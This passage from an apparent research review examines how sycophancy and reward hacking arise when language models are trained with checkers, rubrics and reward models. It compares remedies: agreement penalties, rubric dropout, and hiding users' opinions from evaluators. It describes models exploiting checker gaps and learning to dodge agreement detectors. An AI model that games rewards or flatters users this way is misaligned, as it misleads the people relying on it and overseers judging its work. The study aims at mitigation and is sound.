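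Formal proof checkers come closest to being free of error, but they verify only that a proof establishes the statement it is given for. Somebody has to translate the problem into that statement, and if the translation accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2, any conclusion follows and the checker will accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem. An audit of five collections of formal problems in the proof language Lean reported 4,833 defects, including empty statements of this kind and others that nobody could prove. That count doesn't measure how often the checker accepts bad proofs.

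These rates were mostly measured on fixed sets of answers, and a model in training soon produces different ones. Language models used as checkers also make errors, and more often accept wrong answers. But the figures for programs alone show that "verifiable" describes the scoring method and does not guarantee a correct score.

Developers can look for gaps in a checker before a model finds them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the checker with many constructed answers before training starts, to catch faults such as running only the tests visible to the model. Gupta and Joshi also report that tightening the checks on tasks with software tools cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. They found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

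### What a checker can cover

The clearest cases are mathematics problems with a known answer, programs with tests, formal proofs, logic puzzles and instructions about format. Developers had combined several of these by 2025. The training mix for *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) included mathematics, a required output format, 30,000 coding samples with tests and about 32,000 tasks that require one or more software tools.

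Gupta and Joshi report that by late 2026 researchers had extended the approach to medicine, science and open-ended writing. Much of this growth depends on rubrics and model judges, which bring discretion back, so we can infer little from it about how many more tasks a program can score alone. Gupta and Joshi found audits of checkers for long tasks in which a model acts on its own, but no studies of how those checkers' errors affect training. The research is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

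Even on a suitable problem, the program usually checks only the final answer. Suppose a student asks why she got 12 when the textbook says 15. The program can confirm that the model's reply ends in 15, but it can't determine whether the model found her mistake, reached 15 through two errors that cancelled out, or praised her method when it was wrong. All three replies earn the same reward, so training does not favor the first.

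A rubric could give points for some of these qualities, but a judge would need discretion to apply it. A program alone is still open to Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask objection, however reliably it measures the outcome.

### Sycophancy on tasks without a checker

Sycophancy is one of the things a checker usually leaves unmeasured, so a developer might hope that it would at least not grow during this kind of training. Yang and colleagues measured it before and after the stage with verifiable rewards in two open models:

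| Test | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Flatters the user's self-image when giving advice | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Most of the changes are small, except the rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions on questions of politics, philosophy and research that have no answer key. Yang and colleagues could not trace this rise to particular training examples because the developers release only prompts and rewards for this stage, not answers. The rise shows that sycophancy can grow during a stage with verifiable rewards, but not that the checkers caused it.

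Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked the same OLMo 3 model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with eleven kinds of objection. The share of answers it abandoned rose from 12% to 32% during preference training and then stayed about the same through the stage with verifiable rewards. That stability fits the small change Yang and colleagues found for objections, though the two tests give very different levels. It does not bear on the rise in agreement with opinions.

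A model's average tendency to yield to pressure can stay the same while the questions on which it yields change. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, therefore recorded how far each model yielded on each of 240 moral questions. In most of the models they followed, reinforcement learning after preference training left this pattern largely unchanged. The largest OLMo 2 model was an exception, acquiring most of its pattern at that stage.

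Huang and Cai also studied models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which removes the influence of the stages in between. They tried to predict each model's pattern from its base model's, after allowing for answers that change without any pressure. Using the base model's pattern removed 94% of the remaining prediction error for a model trained only on mathematics and 91% for one trained only on code. These figures fell to 76% and 58% when the questions came in a chat format. For a model trained on following instructions, the figures for the two formats were only 33% and 5%.

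Training on mathematics or code alone thus seems to leave much of a model's existing sycophancy in place. This agrees with *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning kept models closer to their starting point than fine-tuning did across a range of tasks. Side effects still occur. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles but often made models worse at coding. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train copies of one model on different checkers and measure how often each copy agrees with users' opinions.

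A developer can use a checker to discourage agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to a problem with a known answer. A model that repeats the mistake then fails the check, whatever its tone. This works only for beliefs that can be checked against an answer key. Both of Yang and colleagues' models had their highest sycophancy scores on opinions and personal advice, where a program has no correct answer to compare the response with.

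## Making the reward less sensitive to persuasion

No program can compute a score for opinions and personal advice, so a developer still needs an evaluator that flattery might sway. One remedy is to leave this evaluator fully informed but reduce what the model gains by swaying it. In Powell's formula, this means lowering the stakes or the weight on the signal.

### How firms reduce what persuasion can gain

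Milgrom and Roberts give universities as an example in their chapter for Alt and Shepsle. If the central administration sets salaries, research support and teaching loads, professors press for more by comparing themselves with professors in other schools. Some universities instead make each school cover its costs from its own revenue. Professors can still complain, but they gain less from complaining because money cannot easily move between schools.

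Pay and promotion rules work in a similar way. The Japanese firms that Milgrom and Roberts describe also paid senior executives relatively little, so employees had less to gain from winning a top job. Promotion by seniority leaves an employee little to argue about. It does a firm the least harm when the candidates are about equally good, and Milgrom recommends rules for decisions of this kind. However, when pay is compressed, good employees may leave for better pay elsewhere.

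The American conglomerate Tenneco ran into this problem after it bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980. Houston had paid its key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to apply one standard of pay to everyone. Within a year Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees elsewhere in Tenneco wanted Houston's pay, though they also think executives may have misjudged the effect of cutting pay.

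Weaker optimization in training resembles narrowing pay differences. Penalizing agreement or combining scores differently resembles changing the promotion criteria to favour productive work.

### Weaker optimization

Shrinking the rewards may do nothing. If training divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, halving every reward leaves the result unchanged. The developer has to raise the penalty for drifting from the starting model or stop training earlier instead.

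The covariance theorem shows what a larger drift penalty achieves. When the optimization strength t is small, e^(t × r) is close to 1 + t × r, and the theorem of Shapira and colleagues reduces to

change in agreement ≈ t × Cov(A, r)

The same formula holds for any other trait, such as whether an answer explains its reasoning clearly. Doubling the drift penalty halves t, which halves the growth of both agreement and clear explanations.

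For example, suppose that 40% of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief and that agreement adds 1 to the reward. Half of the answers explain their reasoning clearly, which adds 2, and the two traits are independent. The exact formula gives these results:

| Optimization strength | Agrees with the false belief | Explains clearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 40.0% | 50.0% |
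| 0.05 | 41.2% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 42.4% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 98.2% |

Reducing optimization strength from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the increase in agreement from 2.4 points to 1.2, and the increase in clarity from 5.0 to 2.5. The trade-off is better when optimization is strong. Reducing strength from 2 to 1 keeps 79% of the increase in clarity but only 57% of the increase in agreement, because nearly every answer is already clear at strength 2.

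However, weaker optimization isn't always safer. In the earlier example where a few corrections earned very high rewards, reducing the optimization strength from 2 to 1 would have made agreement rise instead of fall.

Early stopping works best when training improves the model at first and harms it later. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observed this pattern in Qwen3 models trained on medical and scientific rubrics. A cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, computed the rewards. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the model's answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

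A developer who stopped training at the peak would have kept the better model. But finding the peak requires a judge that the model hasn't learned to fool, and the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the cheap one. A larger drift penalty doesn't require a second judge, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* it restored appropriate medical answers only at a size where the model had stopped learning.

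### A penalty for agreement

Weaker optimization acts on the whole reward, so it reduces good and bad effects together. Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that acts only on agreement. Under their condition, the trained model must not agree with a false belief more often than the starting model did. Among the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

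A policy here is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a new policy is from the ordinarily trained one. It is the average of log(new probability / trained probability) over the answers the new policy produces. It is zero when the policies are identical and large when the new policy often gives answers that the trained one almost never gives. The closest policy by this measure isn't necessarily the one that users would find most similar or most useful.

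In outline, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Suppose ordinary training has raised agreement. To lower it with the least change, the new policy should keep the trained policy's proportions among the agreeing answers, and likewise among the correcting answers. Changing these proportions would add distance without reducing agreement.
2. Each further cut in agreement adds distance, so the closest policy stops at exactly the starting model's rate.
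3. This shift multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, before rescaling. Because training weights answers by e^(t × r), subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer has the same effect.
4. Let m₁ be the average of e^(t × r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its correcting answers. Agreement returns to its starting rate when e^(−t × λ) × m₁ = m₀.

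The penalty is therefore

λ = (1/t) × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the table's example λ is 1, which exactly cancels the extra reward for agreement. At strength 1, agreement goes back to 40% while 88.1% of answers still explain clearly.

The right penalty can differ from the average gap in reward. In the example with rare, highly rewarded corrections, agreeing answers earn 0.85 more on average, but the formula gives a penalty of only 0.33 at strength 1 and none at strength 2. Subtracting the average gap would push agreement below its starting rate.

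Reducing sycophancy below its starting rate may be desirable, but the condition only stops training from adding to it, so a model that starts out agreeing with 90% of false beliefs may go on doing so. This is a serious limit if most sycophancy is already present before preference training, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues found in three small open models. A larger penalty would reduce sycophancy further, but the no-increase condition doesn't determine how much larger the penalty should be.

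Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts, which keeps average agreement from rising but will be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

### Who decides what counts as agreement

The penalty requires a detector that classifies whether the answer agrees with the prompt. Shapira and colleagues mention three kinds: a model judge, a small model trained for the purpose, and a probe that detects agreement from the trained model's internal activity. All three can make mistakes, partly because users often imply their views. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change. An answer that politely describes several perspectives might be neutral, or it might implicitly endorse the accusation.

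The detector thus has discretion of its own, which training can exploit. If the detector looks for phrases such as "you're right", the model may learn to accept the user's premise without using those phrases. Similarly, employees whose manager punishes flattery may switch to compliments that she doesn't recognize as flattery.

The detector measures only whether the answer shares the user's view, so it would also penalize a model for agreeing that 18 − 12 = 6. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by applying the penalty only to prompts that convey a false belief. Someone then has to decide which beliefs are false. An answer key can settle this for factual questions, but a mistake in the key would train the model to contradict a user who is right. On contested political or personal questions, there may be no fact to check against, and the developer would be choosing which opinions the model should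 resist.

Even if the labels used in training are perfect, the model doesn't have them when it answers, so it has to infer from the prompt whether the user is wrong. If it can't, it may learn to disagree more often in general. A test of the penalty should therefore include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment that supports the general idea of penalizing agreement. Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward, which reduced sycophancy when they used the reward to select the best of several answers. It is still an open question whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

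### Changing how scores combine

A developer who scores answers on several criteria can limit how much any one criterion contributes to the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2025) describes two rules for doing this, as part of a method for training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended tasks.

Under a saturation rule, additional points on a criterion count for less once its score passes a threshold. Suppose a judge scores warmth and accuracy from 0 to 10 and the reward is their sum. Extra compliments raise an answer's warmth from 6 to 9 but crowd out an explanation, which lowers accuracy by 2. The reward rises by 1. If warmth stops counting above 6, the same change lowers the reward by 2. Like compressed pay, saturation reduces the gain from persuasion, but only where more warmth has little value.

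A veto rule cancels the points from every other criterion when an answer fails a critical one. Huang and colleagues used this idea against reward hacking. They examined answers that had received abnormally high rewards in early training runs, sorted the tricks in them into recurring types, and wrote a new rubric against those tricks for the later stages. They report that this prevented sudden spikes in reward and allowed longer training.

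The trained model scored an average of 5.2 percentage points higher than the original across seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following, although it scored 1.9 points lower on one of them. The method also included careful data selection and two stages of training, so the average gain doesn't show how much vetoes or saturation contributed.

Vetoes also make the judge's errors more harmful. A judge that mistakes ordinary politeness for flattery would cancel the entire score of a good answer.

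### Dropping criteria at random

Saturation and veto rules require a developer to know which criteria need limiting. Yang, Guo and colleagues avoided this requirement by removing a new random share of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that no answer could win by being scored on an easier set. The judge still graded the full rubric in one call, so the method required no extra judging.

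They compared runs without dropping to runs that dropped about 30% or 50% of the criteria. These are the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600, on test questions with different rubrics from those used in training:

| Model and subject | None dropped | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
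| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The science results are more convincing than the medical ones, since all six runs with dropping beat the corresponding run without it. The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the 50% run for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and the second run averaged 23.1%, almost the same as without dropping. Nearly every other result comes from a single run.

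Dropping criteria mostly slowed the later decline in scores. The best scores during training were close. The largest medical model peaked at 31.2% without dropping and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped, while the largest science model peaked at 67.5% without dropping and 69.8% with it. The science model's score then fell by 21.5 points without dropping and by 16.4 points with it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the weaker judge credited 29.5% of the science criteria against the stronger judge's verdict, down from 37.3%. A developer able to stop at the peak would therefore have gained little from dropping criteria in medicine and somewhat more in science.

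Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. It scored 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the unmodified rubric. They left out some of POW3R's smoothing and balancing, so the full method might do better.

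Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear in a quarter of steps. Removing similar criteria together makes the requirement disappear in half of steps. In the reported comparisons, this raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain was for the 4-billion-parameter medical model. In the earlier pair of runs with that model, dropping criteria separately scored higher, 26.2% to 25.1%.

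### Random criteria and the unknown supervisor

Random criteria change a model's incentives differently from how masking changed those of the Chinese civil servants, who didn't know which supervisor would evaluate them. Masking halved what an employee could expect to gain from pleasing one supervisor and left the value of ordinary work unchanged. Dropping half of a rubric's criteria at random halves the average reward for a good explanation as well as for a trick, and dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels both reductions.

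Randomly dropping criteria makes a lead that rests on one criterion less reliable than an equal lead spread across many. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. They offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it explains their results.

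The method also has no special effect on sycophancy. If the judge overrates agreeable answers on every criterion, any random selection of criteria will have the same bias.

### Whether criteria should change before incentive strength

Milgrom and Roberts derive an ordering for firms in which criteria change before financial incentives. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* gives a related reason why firms rely on promotion more than on performance pay. Small distortions in who gets which job have a first-order effect on effort but cause only second-order losses. Roughly, halving a distortion halves the motivation but quarters the damage, so a firm can get some motivation with very little loss by favouring productive workers when candidates are nearly equal.

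The mathematics of the agreement penalty supports a similar order in training. In the first example, a developer could reduce agreement from 64.4% to 52.4% by halving the optimization strength from 1 to 0.5, but the share of clear explanations would fall from 88.1% to 73.1%. Keeping the strength at 1 and adding a penalty of 0.5 on agreement achieves the same reduction and leaves clear explanations at 88.1%. More generally, for any chosen rate of agreement, the penalty gives the policy closest to the trained one. Weaker optimization can match it only if the reward responds only to agreement.

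Changing the criteria has a different drawback in training than in firms. A firm that changes its promotion criteria may put the wrong person in a post. A training reward doesn't fill a post, so the drawback is the mistakes made by whoever writes and applies the new criteria. The penalty is better if we assume that its detector makes no such mistakes.

The order could reverse if the detector were unreliable. POW3R changed which criteria mattered most and did worse than leaving the rubric alone, while stopping early would have preserved most of the benefit of dropping criteria. Weaker optimization is an imprecise remedy, but unlike a penalty for agreement, it can also limit the damage from unidentified faults in the reward.

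## Hiding the user's opinion from the evaluator

Hiding the user's opinion from the evaluator prevents it from rewarding an answer for matching that opinion. Unlike a penalty for agreement, this method doesn't require a way to detect agreement. It adapts Milgrom and Roberts' remedy of restricting access to decision makers, but here the developer restricts information about the user.

### The same answer, the same score

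Let q be a question, o a statement of the user's opinion about it, and r the score. The evaluator is blind to the opinion if, for every answer y,

r(q with o, y) = r(q, y)

In words, the same answer gets the same score whether or not the prompt states the user's opinion. For training, it is enough that the opinion changes all the scores by the same amount.

Suppose a user asks how many edges a square pyramid has and adds, "I think the answer is 7." The correct answer is 8, four around the base and four rising to the tip. The model gives 8 in one response and 7 in another, and some raters don't count the edges themselves. When raters can see the user's guess, 60% of them choose the correct response, compared with 90% when they see only the question. Under the usual log-odds formula, the correct response's reward is higher by 0.41 in the first case and by 2.20 in the second. If the model starts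 out equally likely to give either answer and the optimization strength is 1, after training it gives the correct answer 60% of the time if raters saw the guess and 90% if they didn't.

Blinding doesn't make raters accurate. The other 10% chose the wrong answer without any prompting from the user.

Hiding the user's opinion also doesn't remove a bias that the model already has. Suppose the correct answer is 8, and before training the model gives it in 80% of cases when the user offers no opinion (odds of 4 to 1), but in only 50% when she suggests 7 (odds of 1 to 1). Training with a blind reward that multiplies both odds by 9 raises these rates to 97% and 90%. The model is more accurate in both cases, but the user's guess still cuts the odds of a correct answer to a quarter of what they would be without it. This matters because many base models already lean towards claims in the prompt.

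### Neutral prompts for raters

The most direct procedure is to show raters a neutral version of the prompt. After the model has answered the original prompt, a person or a language model deletes the user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is 7", and the raters compare the answers without seeing it. The developer then attaches their choices to the original prompt, so that the reward model learns which answer should score higher when a user states an opinion.

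The editor may delete too much, or may miss an opinion built into the user's question. If the user asks why a square pyramid has 7 edges, the editor has no separate statement to delete and has to write a different question. An editor who also believes the pyramid has 7 edges may not notice the mistake.

Hiding the user's opinion is worth trying because raters seem to favour answers that match it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They used these features to predict the raters' choices and were right for 71.3% of the pairs set aside for testing, about as good as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The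 effect was modest in this dataset, where no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave crowdworkers pairs of answers about 266 common misconceptions. One answer agreed convincingly with the user's mistake, and the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. The workers were not the users who held these beliefs, but every worker could see what the user believed.

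No published experiment appears to have directly compared human raters who see the user's opinion with raters who don't. The nearest evidence is a survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that asked 15 people to rate the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different framing. Average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Two of the 15 participants shifted by 15 points or more, so the average may depend heavily on them. The survey is weak evidence that framing sways people, and it doesn't measure how a user's opinion affects the choice between two answers.

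### Neutral prompts for reward models

A developer can instead hide the user's opinion from the reward model. During training, the language model answers the original prompt, while a second language model rewrites that prompt for the reward model, leaving out the opinion. If the rewriter produces the same neutral text whether or not the original contains the opinion, the invariance condition holds exactly, whatever bias the reward model has learned from its raters. But people can check only a small sample of the rewrites, and the language model can learn to exploit systematic mistakes in the rest. For example, if the rewriter tends to miss opinions that users imply, agreeing with those opinions will still raise the reward.

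Changing what the reward model receives can change which answers score highest. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the preference model for Claude 2 scored it. When they used the scores to select the best of up to 32 answers, the preference model consistently chose less sycophantic answers with the request than without it. However, they left the user's opinion in place, so they tested a remedy related to hiding it.

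Another option is to train the reward model to ignore the opinion. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains for "counterfactual invariance", meaning that the predicted reward should stay the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes. The paper reports that this reduced four kinds of bias, including sycophancy and a preference for length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's internal representation into features that should affect the reward and features that should not. In a test with an irrelevant sycophantic prefix, a standard reward model's results fell by 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 on unfamiliar data, while the divided model's fell much less.

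Training of this kind can use pairs of examples that differ only in the feature to ignore. *DynaCF* (2026) creates these pairs by rewriting the winning answer to neutralize its formatting, length or tone while preserving its content. It keeps the prompt and the losing answer fixed, then measures how much the winner's lead changes and whether the winner now loses.

To train a reward model to ignore the user's opinion, a developer would edit the prompt and keep both answers fixed. In the pyramid example, removing the user's guess raises the correct answer's lead from 0.41 to 2.20. Training should close this gap of 1.79, but it could do so by lowering the lead without the guess to 0.41, so the developer also has to make the neutral score the target.

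### Training the model to answer alike

The trained model itself can also be made invariant to the user's opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with neutral questions, so nobody has to find and delete an opinion. The model answers each question, and a template then adds an opinion, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Fine-tuning teaches the model to give the same answer to both versions. This procedure needs no score, so the model has no evaluator to sway.

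They also tried a second method, which trains the model's internal activity rather than its answers. The activity on the text that both prompts share at the end should match what the clean question produced before training.

The researchers tested both methods on multiple-choice questions to which they had added a wrong suggestion from the user. The table shows how often each model avoided following it:

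| Model | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

In every model, training on answers changed accuracy by less than 2 points on the same questions without suggestions. Training each model on its own current answers helped keep the change small. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

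The method copies whatever the model does on the clean question, including its mistakes. A model that believes a square pyramid has 7 edges will learn to give that answer consistently. This may be related to an earlier result. Wei and colleagues used training examples that separated truth from the user's opinion, and the examples worked best after they removed claims the model could not judge for itself.

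Irpan and colleagues warn that the model may also learn to ignore too much. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a less sycophantic model should still be able to change its mind for good reasons.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, address this by adding a second condition. The model's answer should stay the same when the user adds pressure, such as a claim of authority, but it should change when the evidence in the prompt changes. Their method works as follows:

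1. A language model writes two short contexts for each question, with evidence for opposite conclusions.
2. The model to be trained answers with each context and no pressure. These answers become the reference points.
3. The researchers add a user who insists on one of the conclusions, and combine this pressure with each context.
4. The reward favours answers that stay close to the reference for the context in the prompt.

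A model that never changes its answer scores poorly under this reward, because the reference answer changes with the evidence. But an evasive answer contradicts neither reference answer, and in some training runs the model's answers became short and noncommittal. Mohsin and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning the model on the reference answers first, using a larger drift penalty, and penalizing hedging.

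Sycophancy fell in all five trained models, but the main measures closely resemble the training rewards. A separate test is better evidence because it used kinds of pressure not included in training. In that test, the tendency to follow a suggested wrong answer fell by up to 17 points.

### Rewriting assertions as questions

A rewriter can also work while the model is in use, without training it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each question into ten assertions, ranging from plain statements to strong convictions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, and two model judges scored the responses for sycophancy.

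Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Assertions produced clearly more, and the scores rose with the user's certainty. The researchers then compared several ways of handling assertions. These are their estimates on a statistical scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy:

| Treatment of the user's assertion | Estimate |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 |
| Instruction to respond without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
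| The answering model rewrites it as a question first | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites it as a question | −0.55 |

The separate rewriter worked best, and it was the only version in which the answering model never received the user's assertion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than the rewriter and also less than the plain instruction. That change leaves the opinion in the prompt, so the result suggests that hiding an opinion works better than rewording it.

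The questions had no settled answers, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting makes responses more accurate. Dubois and colleagues also didn't train a model on scores for rewritten prompts. Their result supports the rewriting step, but the effect on training is still unknown.

*SWAY* (2026) leaves the user's opinion in place and asks the model what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. This worked better than a plain instruction against sycophancy, which sometimes backfired. It also removes the need to decide what to delete, but the model must still recognize the assumption.

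### When blind labels still produce sycophancy

A perfectly blind evaluator may not be enough. For about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers labelled the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, without having a rater or judge choose between them. Labels assigned this way can't depend on the user's opinion.

Yet when Blank and colleagues trained a model on labels of this kind, it abandoned correct answers under pressure 35% of the time, compared with 12% before. When they reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

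The data contained no obvious flattery that could explain this. The preferred answers endorsed the user's stance in 5.9% of cases and the rejected answers in 6.4%. When only one answer endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it either.

The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers predicted how sycophantic the trained model was. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. Sycophancy therefore seems to pass to the trained model through small differences spread across the whole dataset.

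Blank and colleagues suggest taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. They studied only one form of sycophancy, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but their result shows that a developer has to consider where the answers come from as well as what the evaluator knows.

### What the answer gives away

An answer can reveal the user's opinion even after it is deleted from the prompt. "You are right, it has 7 edges" and "It has 8 edges, not 7" both show what the user thinks. The invariance condition can still hold, because each answer gets the same score with either prompt. But a rater who infers the user's view may give credit for agreeing with it, and training will then reinforce agreement.

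A rater might also find "You are right" puzzling after a question that states no opinion, and mark it down. This would discourage flattery, but equally discourage the model from telling a user who guessed 8 that she was correct.

An editor could remove such phrases before the rater reads the answer. This is easy for "You are right" but harder for "not 7", which corrects a specific mistake. Measures of sycophancy may also confuse acknowledging someone's view with agreeing with it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) examined human-written responses that had been rewritten to show first that the writer had listened. A measure of social sycophancy flagged almost every rewritten response as validating or more positive, so an editor who relied on it would remove courtesy along with flattery.

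Alternatively, the model could answer the neutral prompt, and raters could score only those answers. The answers would not reflect the user's opinion, but raters would never see how the model responds to a user who states one. Consistency training could address this by teaching the model to give such users the same answers it gives to the neutral prompt.

### Separating facts from opinions

Suppose a user writes that she has a throat infection, is allergic to penicillin and thinks she needs amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. If the rewriter deletes everything she said about herself, a rater may prefer an answer that recommends a drug that is dangerous for her. Like the anonymous résumés in France, the neutral prompt could hurt the person it was supposed to help.

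Even if the rewriter removes only opinions, such as the user's view about amoxicillin, and keeps facts, such as her allergy, the rater loses useful context. A good answer would warn her specifically against amoxicillin, but a rater who doesn't know she is considering it may see the warning as unnecessary.

The user's opinion is often also the subject of the question. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that users of health chatbots frequently ask leading questions about treatment, such as whether they should take a particular drug for their condition. The drug may or may not be appropriate, and deleting its name would leave the rater with a different question.

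Users also express opinions through word choice. *ELEPHANT* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to approach a "difficult coworker". If the rewriter keeps "difficult", the rater may accept the user's side of the story, but without the word the rater no longer knows why the user wants advice.

What users say about themselves can also be mistaken. The woman with the throat infection may have had a rash as a child and wrongly taken it for an allergy. Mohsin and colleagues count a user's reasoning about how a drug acts in the body as evidence, and "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure. That works for their purpose, but a doctor who has examined a patient knows things the model doesn't, so her opinion also provides some evidence. The researchers could separate pressure from evidence because they controlled how each entered the prompt, but real users mix them.

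An example in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) shows that even a careful rewrite can change more than the user's opinion. In the original prompt, the user is sure that everyone at a meeting disliked her idea, and she asks not to be given fake reassurance. The neutral version says that people were quiet after she presented the idea, and asks how to interpret this. It removes her conclusion, but it also drops her request and adds the silence, which she never mentioned. The paper uses the rewrite to compare the effects of different cues. If raters were given this version, they would favour answers to a situation that the user had not described.

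In some requests, the user's view is part of the task. If someone wants a speech arguing that a town should ban cars from its centre, a rater who sees only a neutral question about whether the town should do so would mark down a good one-sided speech. *FIGS* (2026) handles such cases with rules for a model judge. In one example, a user asks for a notice closing a stall and then demands sharper wording. The judge may fault the model for giving in without a new reason, but not for writing the notice, because the user asked for it. The judge can apply this rule only if it sees what the user asked for.

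Requests for comfort are harder to handle. Dubois and colleagues suggest exempting contexts where users explicitly want validation or reassurance. But a user who writes "Please tell me I was right to leave him" is asking for comfort and also stating a judgment that may be wrong. Exempting her prompt would remove the protection where models may need it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models judged people's actions and opinions in independent evaluations and in replies to the users. In the replies, all seven shifted towards agreeing or taking no stance.

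A developer could tell the rewriter to delete a user's remark only if it doesn't affect which answer is best. This test is more reliable for the correctness of an answer than for how well it helps a particular user. Suppose a user asks how many edges a square pyramid has and adds, "I think the answer is 7." Her guess doesn't change the correct answer, which is 8, but it might change which explanation is best. The best one might point out the edge she probably missed, which a rater would value more after seeing her guess.

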